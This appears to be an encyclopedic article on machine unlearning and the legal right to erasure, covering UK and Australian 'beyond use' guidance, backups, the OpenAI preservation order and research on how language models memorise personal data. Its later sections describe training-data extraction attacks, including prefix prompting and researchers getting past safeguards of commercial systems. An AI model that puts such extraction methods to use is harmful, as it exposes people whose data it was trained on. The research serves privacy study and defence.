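# Machine unlearning and putting personal data "beyond use"

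## Personal data after it has been used: copies, models and the right to erasure

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove what a trained AI model learned from particular pieces of its training data. Putting data "beyond use" is simpler. An organisation keeps data that it cannot yet delete, but prevents any use or disclosure of it. Both address the limits of ordinary deletion. People in Europe, the United Kingdom, California and elsewhere can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, but by then the organisation may have copied the data into backups and trained models on it. Ordinary deletion is slow to remove data from backups and does not remove what a model has learned from it.

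### The right to erasure

The European right comes from Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A person can demand erasure on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
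- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing succeeds without any such weighing);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law obliges the controller to erase them;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the strength of consent.

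The United Kingdom kept Article 17 when it left the EU. The current UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* adds a seventh ground for erasure. It applies when a controller holds data because of an allegation made by, for example, someone convicted of stalking the person the data is about, and the controller has investigated the allegation and decided to take no further action.

The right to erasure has exceptions. A controller may keep data so far as it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a former employee who asks their employer to erase everything. The employer can refuse because it must still report salary details to the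 tax authority. An exception covers only the processing that needs it, so a controller may have to erase one part of a record and keep another.

A controller has one month to reply, and must say either that it has erased the data or why it will not. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, provided it explains the delay within the first month. In the UK, *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 restates these limits and specifies that time runs from when the controller receives the request or, if later, any proof of identity or fee it may properly ask for. The controller must also tell anyone it has passed the data to about any erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

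In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities questioned organisations across Europe about erasure, and 764 controllers answered. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published the results in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". About 70% of the controllers received fewer than ten requests a year, and many of the smaller ones had no procedure for handling them. Most controllers either rarely refused requests or refused more than half of them. The authorities that ran enforcement actions found the refusals mostly justified, although the report also describes controllers that applied an exception automatically without examining the individual case.

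### One customer's record

Suppose a customer, Marta Lind, buys a knee brace from an online sports shop. She enters her name, address and email. A week later she asks the support chat whether she can wear the brace so soon after an operation on her left knee. The shop now holds her contact details, one order, and a message about her health. Health data is special category data under the GDPR, which protects it more strictly than other personal data.

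In the live database this record fills a few rows, each with Marta's customer number. The shop can find them with one query and delete them with another. If she asks for erasure, the shop may have to keep the invoice for tax purposes while it deletes the rest, and it should tell the courier that received her address about the erasure. The GDPR does not define deletion, as Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* points out, and in practice the term has covered purging, anonymising and delisting data. Closing an account is not enough. The EDPB found that some controllers let people delete a profile or an app but kept the data in their internal systems, believing they had complied.

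Even a real delete command does not erase data from a disk at once. According to *ExD* (2023), the system usually marks an item as deleted, hides it from every user interface and releases its space for reuse, but the contents stay on the storage medium, where certain tools can recover them. Google Cloud, which rents storage to other companies, aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours and may allow customers up to 30 days to undo a mistake. Clearing the data from live systems generally takes about two months from the request, and the backups expire within six months.

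Marta's data next goes into the shop's backups, which copy the whole database each night. Deleting it from the live database keeps it out of future backups but doesn't remove it from existing ones. The shop could delete her data from every old backup, which may make the backups less useful, or wait until newer backups overwrite them. The ICO accepts waiting if the shop puts the backup beyond use in the meantime and tells Marta plainly what will happen to her data. Half of the authorities in the European exercise had concerns about backups, and many controllers left backups out of erasure without giving a reason.

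In spring the shop's engineers export a year of support chats to train a customer-service assistant. They remove names and customer numbers, but Marta's message still mentions the operation, the date and the street where the courier should deliver the brace. Her data are now in a text file with no field identifying the message as hers, so the engineers must find them before they can delete them. They may prefer to anonymise the file, a common substitute for deletion, but this works only if nobody can identify her afterwards. Some of the controllers in the EDPB survey had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

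Then the engineers train the model, which produces a very large file of numbers, none of them labelled with Marta's name. "Delete" could now mean destroying the model, retraining it without her message, or altering the numbers until her message no longer has any effect. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers, says it would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17 to require destroying a model built from thousands of people's data because one of them asked. It adds that lawyers still dispute whether and how the article applies to models.

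The last stage is output. Another customer asks the assistant about braces after surgery, and the reply includes a detail from Marta's chat. The shop can delete that reply from its logs, but the model can produce it again the next day. The ICO reads the right to erasure as covering data that a controller holds when the request arrives, not data that may be created later. That reading does not easily cover a sentence the model has not yet written. A language model can also produce sentences about Marta that do not come from her record, since it can invent a birthday or an illness for a real person.

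### What training does to the record

A language model takes in a piece of text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. A modern model has billions of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that training sets these numbers from examples, whereas programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows.

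Training proceeds by gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicts them; this measure is the loss. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch. In symbols, one update is

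*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η ∇*L*(*w*ₜ; *B*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ stands for all the parameters before the update, *B*ₜ for the batch, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Say the batch contains Marta's message, and the model has read "an operation on my left" and given "knee" a probability of 5%. The update nudges the parameters so that "knee" becomes slightly more probable. The same parameters also serve the model's grammar, its French and its knowledge of shoe sizes.

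Developers do this in stages. In pre-training, they run the procedure over billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a general base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as the shop's support chats. Personal data can enter at either stage. The shop controls its fine-tuning file, so it can repeat that step without Marta's message. But if she once described her operation on a public forum, the post may have gone into the base model, which another company trained and the shop cannot retrain.

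### Why there is no row to delete

The shop could not reliably undo the effect of Marta's message by logging every update and subtracting the one her message caused, as a toy model with a single parameter shows. The parameter starts at 0, and each record is a number that pulls the parameter halfway towards itself. (This is gradient descent with loss ½(*w* − *x*)² for a record *x*, and η = 0.5.) Marta's record is 10 and the next customer's is 4.

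| | Start | After Marta's record (10) | After the next record (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Marta | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Trained without Marta | 0 | – | 2 |

Erasing Marta's record from the model means changing the parameter from 4.5 to 2, the value it would have had without her. Subtracting her update of 5 gives −0.5 instead, because her record also changed how far the next record moved the parameter. In a real model, a record affects every later update in this way, across billions of parameters at once.

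*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Kris Shrishak's report for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, lists this dependence among the main technical obstacles to erasure, along with the randomness of training. Training programs draw and order their batches at random, so two runs on identical data can produce different parameters. There is therefore no single "model without Marta" to check the result against, only a range of models that training without her data could have produced.

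Bogen and colleagues conclude that engineers can treat a training set like a database, but not a model. They can find and remove an example before training, but afterwards they have no clean way to locate it in the parameters, where its traces "remain entangled" (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, *Memory Undone*, 2026). According to Shrishak, erasure requires deleting both the personal data in the training set and the influence of those data on the trained model. The problem of removing that influence created a field of research.

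### Unlearning, and the other responses

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, described in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* how a piece of data spreads through a system into copies, statistics and models. They called this trail the data's lineage and argued that users should be able to have all of it forgotten. Their reasons included security (an attacker may have planted the data) and usefulness, but privacy came first, and they cited the European Court of Justice's "right to be forgotten" ruling, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The GDPR did not yet exist. Research on removing single examples from one type of model is older and was called "decremental learning", but *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) credits the legal right with giving rise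 to the field.

Cao and Yang took retraining from scratch as the obvious solution and looked for something faster. Their method suits models that depend on the data only through a few sums. If the toy model above were the average of its records, the shop could store the total, 14, and the count, 2. To remove Marta's record, it would subtract 10 from the total and 1 from the count, which gives exactly the right new average, 4. The method cut the time to remove one example from a detector of malicious web code from over a day to less than a second. A large neural network can't be reduced to a few sums, so the problem remains open for the models that now matter most.

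A controller in the shop's position has four broad responses. The first is to restrict access to the data. This suits backups, and possibly the training file, where the data are still stored as data and the shop can control who uses them. It does not change a model that is already answering customers.

It can remove the influence of Marta's message with a guarantee, either by retraining without the message or by a method that provably gives the same or nearly the same result. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call full retraining the "gold standard", but they keep the quotation marks because retraining has two limits. It is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and a model that was never trained on a given text can still produce something like it by generalising from its other training data.

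Instead of retraining the model, the shop could adjust it to behave as if it had not seen the message. Much of the technical literature is about such approximate methods. They need far less computation, but they come with no proof that the message is gone, so the shop would have to rely on tests to tell whether it had been removed or had only become harder to elicit.

The shop can also leave the model unchanged and control how people use it. It can filter Marta's details out of the assistant's replies and keep her chats out of every future training run. Bogen and colleagues insist on distinguishing between suppressing outputs and removing data, since a person who asks for deletion may not be asking about outputs at all. A filter would keep Marta's operation out of the replies only as long as it caught every way of asking about it, and the parameters her message helped to set would stay the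 same.

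## Putting stored data beyond use

The term "beyond use" comes from guidance that the ICO published in August 2012. The fifth principle of the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, barred organisations from keeping personal data for longer than their purposes required. In practice they had to delete it, though the Act did not define deletion. Paper files were easy to destroy, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) mentions shredding and incineration in its summary of the guidance for employers. Electronic records were harder to delete, because "deleted" data may still exist on an organisation's systems.

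Those systems often could not delete records, only move them from the live database to an archive, according to *ICO issues guidance on deleting personal data* (2012), an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some organisations told people that their data was gone even though staff could have restored it. In an article for the law firm Osborne Clarke, Gold (2012) says the ICO wanted its guidance to counteract this problem. The ICO also wanted organisations to protect any data they had "deleted" but still held.

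### The 2012 conditions

The ICO promised a "realistic approach". It would accept that a controller had put data beyond use, even without deleting it, on four conditions:

1. The controller is unable to use the data, or will not attempt to use it, to inform a decision about anyone or in any way that affects the person.
2. It gives no other organisation access to the data.
3. It surrounds the data with appropriate technical and organisational security.
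4. It commits to deleting the data permanently if that becomes possible, and as soon as it does.

A controller must normally give people a copy of the data it holds about them when they ask, a duty known as subject access. If it met all four conditions, the ICO would not enforce this duty for data put beyond use, or act against the controller for keeping that data too long. A court could still order the controller to hand the data over, according to the guidance quoted in Out-Law News' *Firms do not always need to delete personal data*. The ICO therefore told controllers to work on technical solutions that would stop the problem from recurring.

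One of the ICO's two examples was data that a controller has deleted and does not intend to use again, but that still exists "in the electronic ether" until other data overwrites it. The ICO considered such data no longer live and thought the rules no longer applied to it. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance on the deletion* (2012) reports that the ICO took this view because it thought inert data less likely to harm anyone, but that it wanted controllers to treat archived data like live data.

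The other example was data on a live system that the controller should have deleted but cannot, because deleting it would also delete other information in the same batch. For example, a court might order the deletion of everything about one man whose details are in a file with other people's. A scanned page listing twenty customers, stored as a single image on a write-once disc, would create the same problem. The controller's promise matters much more here than in the first example, because the batch stays intact and readable until somebody changes the system, while data in the "ether" will eventually be overwritten.

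### Current guidance in the UK

The GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 have since replaced the 1998 Act. Several of the ICO's pages still use the phrase but do not repeat the four conditions.

Putting data beyond use now applies mainly to backups. How a controller erases data from them may depend on its backup schedule and the technical means available. If the controller keeps an old backup only until its scheduled replacement and uses the data for no other purpose, the ICO thinks a significant risk may be unlikely, depending on the context. In the April 2024 version of its more general guidance on storage limitation, the ICO acknowledges that a controller cannot always erase every trace of electronic data, and calls putting it beyond use "the key issue".

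The phrase also appears in the rules for police and other bodies that process data for law enforcement. In *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, the ICO tells them to have systems that can carry out an erasure request. If deletion "is not technically possible", they should at least put the data beyond use. The ICO has had this page under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law.

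The ICO's *Disposal and deletion*, part of a toolkit for audits, gives a similar instruction without using the phrase "beyond use". Where a system prevents deletion, staff should move records out of reach and restrict access to them. But the ICO also expects an organisation to report any failure to delete electronic records on schedule as an incident. This is stricter than its 2012 position, under which it took no further interest once an organisation met the conditions.

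Subject access has changed more. The ICO states in *How do we find and retrieve the relevant information?* (2025) that there is "no technology exemption" for archives and backups. Controllers need procedures for finding a person's data there and should try as hard as they would if they wanted the data themselves, although the search need only be reasonable and proportionate. But a controller does not have to pay experts to recreate data that it has tried to discard permanently and never intends to access again. This exception does not cover an email in a "Deleted items" folder, since anyone can open the folder.

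The 2012 example of data awaiting overwriting thus remains almost unchanged. The ICO does not state whether a controller must search a backup that it has put beyond use. Backups fall within the search, but the controller has resolved never to use the erased person's data in this one. Searching may defeat the purpose of putting the data beyond use, because if the controller has to restore a whole database to find one person's record, that record becomes usable again. A cautious controller would tell the person that the backup exists and explain why it considers a search disproportionate.

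### The Australian version

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), adopted the idea with stricter wording. Under the eleventh Australian Privacy Principle, an organisation must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information it no longer needs. The OAIC's *APP Guidelines* (2025) treat putting electronic information beyond use as a reasonable step to destroy it where irretrievable destruction is not possible. The approach has a firmer legal basis in Australia than in the UK, because the Australian duty requires only reasonable steps, so an organisation that puts data beyond use can comply with it. In 2012 the ICO merely agreed not to pursue a controller that had failed to delete.

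| | United Kingdom, 2012 | Australia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "not able, or will not attempt" to use the data in decisions about people or in ways that affect them | "not able, and will not attempt" to use or disclose the data at all |
| Access by others | does not give access | cannot give access |
| Security | appropriate technical and organisational measures | the same plus physical measures, with at least access controls, logs and audit trails |
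| Eventual deletion | commits to permanent deletion when possible | commits to reasonable steps towards irretrievable destruction when possible |

The change from "or" to "and" matters most. A British controller could keep a readable file and promise not to use it. An Australian organisation must also be unable to use it. Taken literally, this is a demanding test, because a company that can restore its own backup can use the data in it. The Australian ban on use is also broader. Under the first British condition, a controller could arguably have compiled statistics from the data, provided they affected nobody in it. Only the fourth condition is less strict in the Australian version, because "reasonable steps" is a slightly weaker commitment than deletion.

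The OAIC expects organisations to need to put data beyond use "only in very limited circumstances". Its example resembles the ICO's batch, except that the organisation must also have a duty to keep the other information that would be destroyed. Inconvenience, time and cost do not by themselves excuse a failure to destroy data. The duty to destroy data covers archived copies and backups. The OAIC does not mention waiting for a backup to expire, although an organisation could argue that a short wait is reasonable.

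These conditions date back to at least 2019, when the OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principle 11* set them out in the same words. Its companion document, the OAIC's *Guide to securing personal information* (2024), says it is "not legally binding", but the regulator refers to it when investigating whether an organisation has complied.

### Marta's record in the backups

Suppose the online shop keeps each nightly backup for 35 days and then overwrites it. Marta's erasure request arrives on 1 June. On 3 June the shop deletes her record from the live database, apart from the invoice it must keep for tax. The backup from the night of 2 June is the last that contains the whole record, and the shop will overwrite it on 7 July. Its reply to Marta is due by 1 July, when several backups still hold her data. The shop should tell her that it has deleted her record from its live systems and will overwrite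 the last backup copy on 7 July.

Until then the shop has to leave the old backups alone. It can limit access to two administrators and log every time they open a file. Its engineers may not load an old backup into a test system to get realistic customer data, and its marketing team may not search one for lapsed customers, because both would be using the data for another purpose.

On 10 June the engineers discover that a faulty update has been corrupting orders for a week, and they restore the backup of 2 June. This also puts Marta's record back in the customer database, so the shop's newsletter will reach her the next morning. That night's backup would also copy her record and keep it until 15 July, and another restoration would restart the retention period.

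To prevent this, the shop needs a short list of its erasures, with a customer number and date for each. It must store the list outside the database, because restoring a backup would otherwise wipe out the latest entries. Before reconnecting the restored database to the website, the engineers run every deletion on the list again. According to *Data deletion from backups*, by the consultancy ODO 24, the French data protection authority (CNIL) expects an arrangement like this. The shop can remove Marta from the list after 7 July, when no remaining backup contains her record.

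The exported support chats don't fit this cycle because the training file has no expiry date. The batch example doesn't help much either. The shop may find it hard to pick out Marta's message, but it can delete the whole file, since it has no duty to keep the other customers' chats.

### Archiving, restriction, anonymisation and key destruction

Archived data, unlike data put beyond use, remains subject to all the usual rules, because an organisation archives records it may want again. The ICO accepts that moving data offline lowers the risk of misuse or mistakes, but a controller may do so only if it can still justify holding the data, and it must search the archive when someone asks for a copy. It can keep data indefinitely, with safeguards, if it uses the data only for public-interest archiving, research or statistics.

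Restriction of processing comes closer to putting data beyond use. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can demand restriction in four situations: while the controller checks data whose accuracy the person disputes, while the controller considers the person's objection to processing, when the processing was unlawful but the person prefers restriction to erasure, and when the controller no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim. The controller may then store the data, but may otherwise process it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests.

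Restricting data may involve the same technical means as putting it beyond use, such as a separate system or passwords. But restricted data is kept because somebody may need it later, while data beyond use remains only because the controller cannot yet get rid of it. The ICO's law-enforcement guidance gives the example of a local authority that received the wrong age for a suspect in a benefit fraud investigation. The authority should restrict the record rather than erase or correct it, because the record is evidence of how it conducted the investigation, and should not use it for anything else.

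Anonymisation, if it works, removes the need for a locked store. The OAIC suggests it where the information still has value, for instance to researchers, and expects the organisation to manage the risk of re-identification. OpenAI uses a version of this approach. According to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, when a user deletes a chat, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account. Free text is hard to anonymise because it can contain details like the street and date of surgery in Marta's message. Mistakes can also do more harm than they do with data beyond use, because an organisation will share and reuse a file that it wrongly believes to be anonymous.

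An organisation can also encrypt data and later destroy the key. The shop would have to prepare for this by giving each customer a different key, encrypting the customer's record with it before storage, and keeping the keys in a small separate database. Every backup then contains only the encrypted record. When Marta asks for erasure, the shop destroys her key. All copies of her record become unreadable at once, including those on tapes in a warehouse, so restoring an old backup no longer makes her data readable.

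This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The shop must back up its keys too, and anyone who finds a surviving copy of Marta's key could use it to decrypt her record. The encryption must also resist attack for as long as anyone keeps the files, and the method doesn't protect copies that staff made in plain text, such as the exported chats. Neither regulator mentions keys in its conditions. Still, a controller that has destroyed every copy of a key is "not able" to use the data, which goes further than a promise that it "will not attempt" to. That makes this method the most convincing way to meet the Australian test.

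With a suppression list, an organisation keeps using a little data about a person so that it does not use the rest. If the shop erased every trace of Marta and later bought a mailing list with her address on it, it would start writing to her again. The ICO therefore advised in 2012 that organisations keep a record of people who opt out of marketing, and its later guidance allows a business to keep enough information about a former customer to leave that person out of future campaigns. Gold reports that the British advertising code of the time went further and required marketers to hold limited information for suppression only. The shop could store a coded version of Marta's email address rather than the address itself. The coded version would still be personal data, because the list works only if the shop can use it to recognise her.

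### The chats that OpenAI had to keep

In 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep conversations that its users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, argued that it was destroying evidence, because some of the conversations might contain their articles. At a court conference in January the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve the conversations wholesale. But she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and whether there was a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

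The judge, Wang (2025), still had no satisfactory answer by May. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, pointing out that it already retained tens of billions of conversations and arguing that a relatively small number of deleted ones could add little. Wang refused on 16 May. She returned to a hypothetical user she had described in January, who uses ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks for all the chats to be deleted. If such users exist, the deleted chats differ from the rest, and a sample of the remaining chats would mislead the court. By then OpenAI had told her that it was taking steps to comply despite "many practical and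 engineering challenges", which answered her question about whether it could comply.

OpenAI's lawyers objected again in a 3 June filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang had already told the parties at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

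OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes how the company stored the chats. It kept them under a legal hold in a separate secure system, where only a small, audited legal and security team could access them, and only to meet legal obligations. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store none of their data. When asked whether the order broke the GDPR, OpenAI replied only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards.

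The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) settled the dispute and ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI agreed to go on storing what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A user in London who deleted a chat in June could therefore expect OpenAI to erase it some months late, while a user in Toronto could not know when OpenAI would erase theirs. OpenAI must also continue to preserve the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them news sites, regardless of where the logs come from.

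OpenAI's store does well against the 2012 conditions on security and on keeping the data out of the company's ordinary business, but badly on the rest. OpenAI had to keep the chats because the other side might want to use them as evidence, so they were never beyond use in the ICO's sense. Restriction of processing, which allows use for legal claims, describes their position better. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would not hand the data to the newspaper or the court "at this time". It also could not promise to delete the chats by a given date, since that depended on the litigation.

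The lawsuit has continued for more than a year since the order ended. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs dating from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected texts. The article does not report that these logs came from the segregated store. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling at the start of November.

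### A regulator's policy and a controller's promise

The UK approach rests on the ICO's policy. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires erasure "without undue delay", and technical difficulty is not among its exceptions. The ICO can set its own enforcement priorities, but a person dissatisfied with the outcome can go to court, where a judge would apply the article and need not follow the ICO's policy. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, predicted in Out-Law News that other regulators would take "a very different view" of a controller that merely undertakes not to use data. If the CNIL allows erased data to remain in backups as long as it never returns to the live system, the gap seems narrower than Scanlon expected, at least on backups.

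Scanlon also objected that the ICO did not explain how a controller shows that it "will not attempt" to use data, and this objection has held up better. Nobody can inspect a controller's intentions, but the logs and audit trails that the OAIC requires at least let an auditor see who opened the files. The person concerned cannot see these records. Under the 2012 policy, she even lost the right to a copy of the data, which is the usual way to find out what an organisation still holds.

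Putting data beyond use is also reversible, as the restored backup and the OpenAI order show. New managers may find a use for old records. The controller's commitment does not bind a thief, and the OAIC warns that holding too much information increases the harm from a breach. How long the data is kept therefore matters, but the 2012 conditions set no limit. A backup on a 35-day cycle exposes Marta to these risks for five weeks. With an undeletable batch, the controller has committed to delete the data when that becomes possible, but has little reason to make it possible sooner.

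A statute could settle some of this, and the European Commission has proposed a comparable duty for special category data that a developer cannot remove from an AI system without disproportionate effort. A controller can at least meet the 2012 conditions for stored copies, but it is less clear that it can do so for a model in daily use.

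## How a trained model holds personal data

A language model has memorised a piece of training text when it gives that particular text an unusually high probability. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from extraction, which is getting the memorised text out by prompting the model. Some memorised text does not come out reliably under any prompt, so a model may hold more of Marta's message than anyone can demonstrate.

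The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words, fragments of words or single digits), each calculated from what comes before it:

*P*(text | prompt) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose Marta's message ended with an eight-digit phone number, one token per digit. A model that was not trained on the number gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the whole number has a probability of about one in a hundred million. If training has raised each digit's probability to 0.95, the whole number has a probability of about 0.66, and the model will complete it correctly about two times in three.

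### Why some records stick

Each time a text recurs in the training data, training moves the model another step towards reproducing it. In the toy model, where Marta's record moved the parameter from 0 to 5, a second and third pass would move it to 7.5 and 8.75. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) names duplication as a known cause of memorisation. The copies need not be exact, because models can assemble a memory from overlapping texts, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). If a support agent repeated Marta's details to her and she quoted them again the next day, the shop's file contains three versions of them.

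A model can learn to predict a common question, such as how long delivery takes, from thousands of customers' messages together, but it can predict a rare detail, such as the date of Marta's operation, only by storing it. Storing unusual cases can even make a model better at handling similar ones, and models sometimes memorise a text they have met only once, as *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier research. However, *Beyond the Black Box* describes a finding that less predictable text is harder to memorise. A stock phrase is therefore easier to memorise than a phone number, but a model that produces the right phone number is much less likely to have done so by chance.

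Larger models memorise more. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured this on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same public collection of text. They hand-checked 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the collection. For each one, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and let it continue with its most probable tokens. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model 2.7%.

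| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers (no country code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

Model size made a large difference for email addresses and almost none for phone numbers. This may be because the text before an email address often includes its owner's name, which a larger model can use to predict the address.

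### Extraction and membership inference

Extracting training data from language models became a research subject in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts how later researchers bypassed the safeguards of commercial systems and extracted training text at scale. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

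Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a training document and checking whether it continues word for word. However, a good model can also continue many texts it was not trained on. One team searched for short prompts that make a model produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and counted success as a sign of memorisation. To show how badly such tests can mislead, Cooper and colleagues used the same procedure to get an older model, Llama 2, to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

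Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. If *N* is the number of these control texts and *k* of them score at least as high as the text under suspicion, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1)

The shop could apply this to Marta by setting aside 99 similar support chats before training. If her message scores higher than all of them, *p* is 1/100, meaning a message outside the training data would score this high only once in a hundred times. The open model OLMo 2 correctly completed 7.5% of ten-token Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.8% of those outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

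With longer passages, the same method detects memorisation that no prompting would reveal. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is an average of about 29% per token, which is far too high for an unseen passage of that length, but sampling from the model would practically never produce the passage. Failing to extract a text therefore doesn't show that it is absent from the model.

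Membership inference tests only whether a given record was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. The tester must already have the record but does not need the model to reproduce it. These tests have worked on image classifiers but mostly fail on large language models. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages, and found that they did little better than chance. This could mean either that most single records leave hardly any trace in the model or that the tests are not sensitive enough to detect it.

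### How much comes out in practice

Luo and colleagues also doubt the extraction figures for personal data. They tested models from the mGPT family in 32 languages, giving them the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. The largest model completed 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. When it completed an email address correctly, the prompt already contained on average 90% of the address in some form, usually as a name or organisation. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

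Some of the 13.6% that Subramani and colleagues found is therefore probably guesswork, since they did not exclude clues. But the two figures come from different models and training data, and the stricter method discards every address that resembles its owner's name, even if the model has memorised it. A comparison with addresses outside the training data, of the kind Cooper and colleagues propose, would separate memorisation from guesswork better than a filter does.

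One way to extract training data is to prompt a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document, which ordinary users don't do. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this attack with everyday sentences on three open models and checked every output against the complete training data. The longest run of tokens that matched a training document averaged 25 to 32 under attack and 13 to 18 with everyday sentences. At most 0.03% of outputs from everyday sentences were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When the models received no prompt or one common word, they reproduced about as much training text as under attack, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and data. Most of this was text that recurs across the internet, such as software licences and templates.

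Marta's old forum post is therefore unlikely to be extractable, because it is one text among billions. Her support chat is more exposed because the shop's fine-tuning file is small and engineers commonly train on such a file several times.

### Repeating, inferring and inventing

A model can produce three kinds of statement about a person, and deleting that person's record has a different effect on each.

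The model can repeat the record. If the assistant repeats the street and date from Marta's chat to another customer, retraining without the chat removes the source of that reply, unless other training data contains the same details.

A model can also infer a fact about someone from other people's data. Someone who asks for Marta Lind's email address may get "marta.lind" followed by the name of a popular provider, and this may be correct. Luo and colleagues saw mGPT construct addresses from names this way in several languages, whether or not the address was in the training data. The model learned the pattern from thousands of other people's addresses. Retraining it without Marta's address would not change the pattern, and probably would not change the answer.

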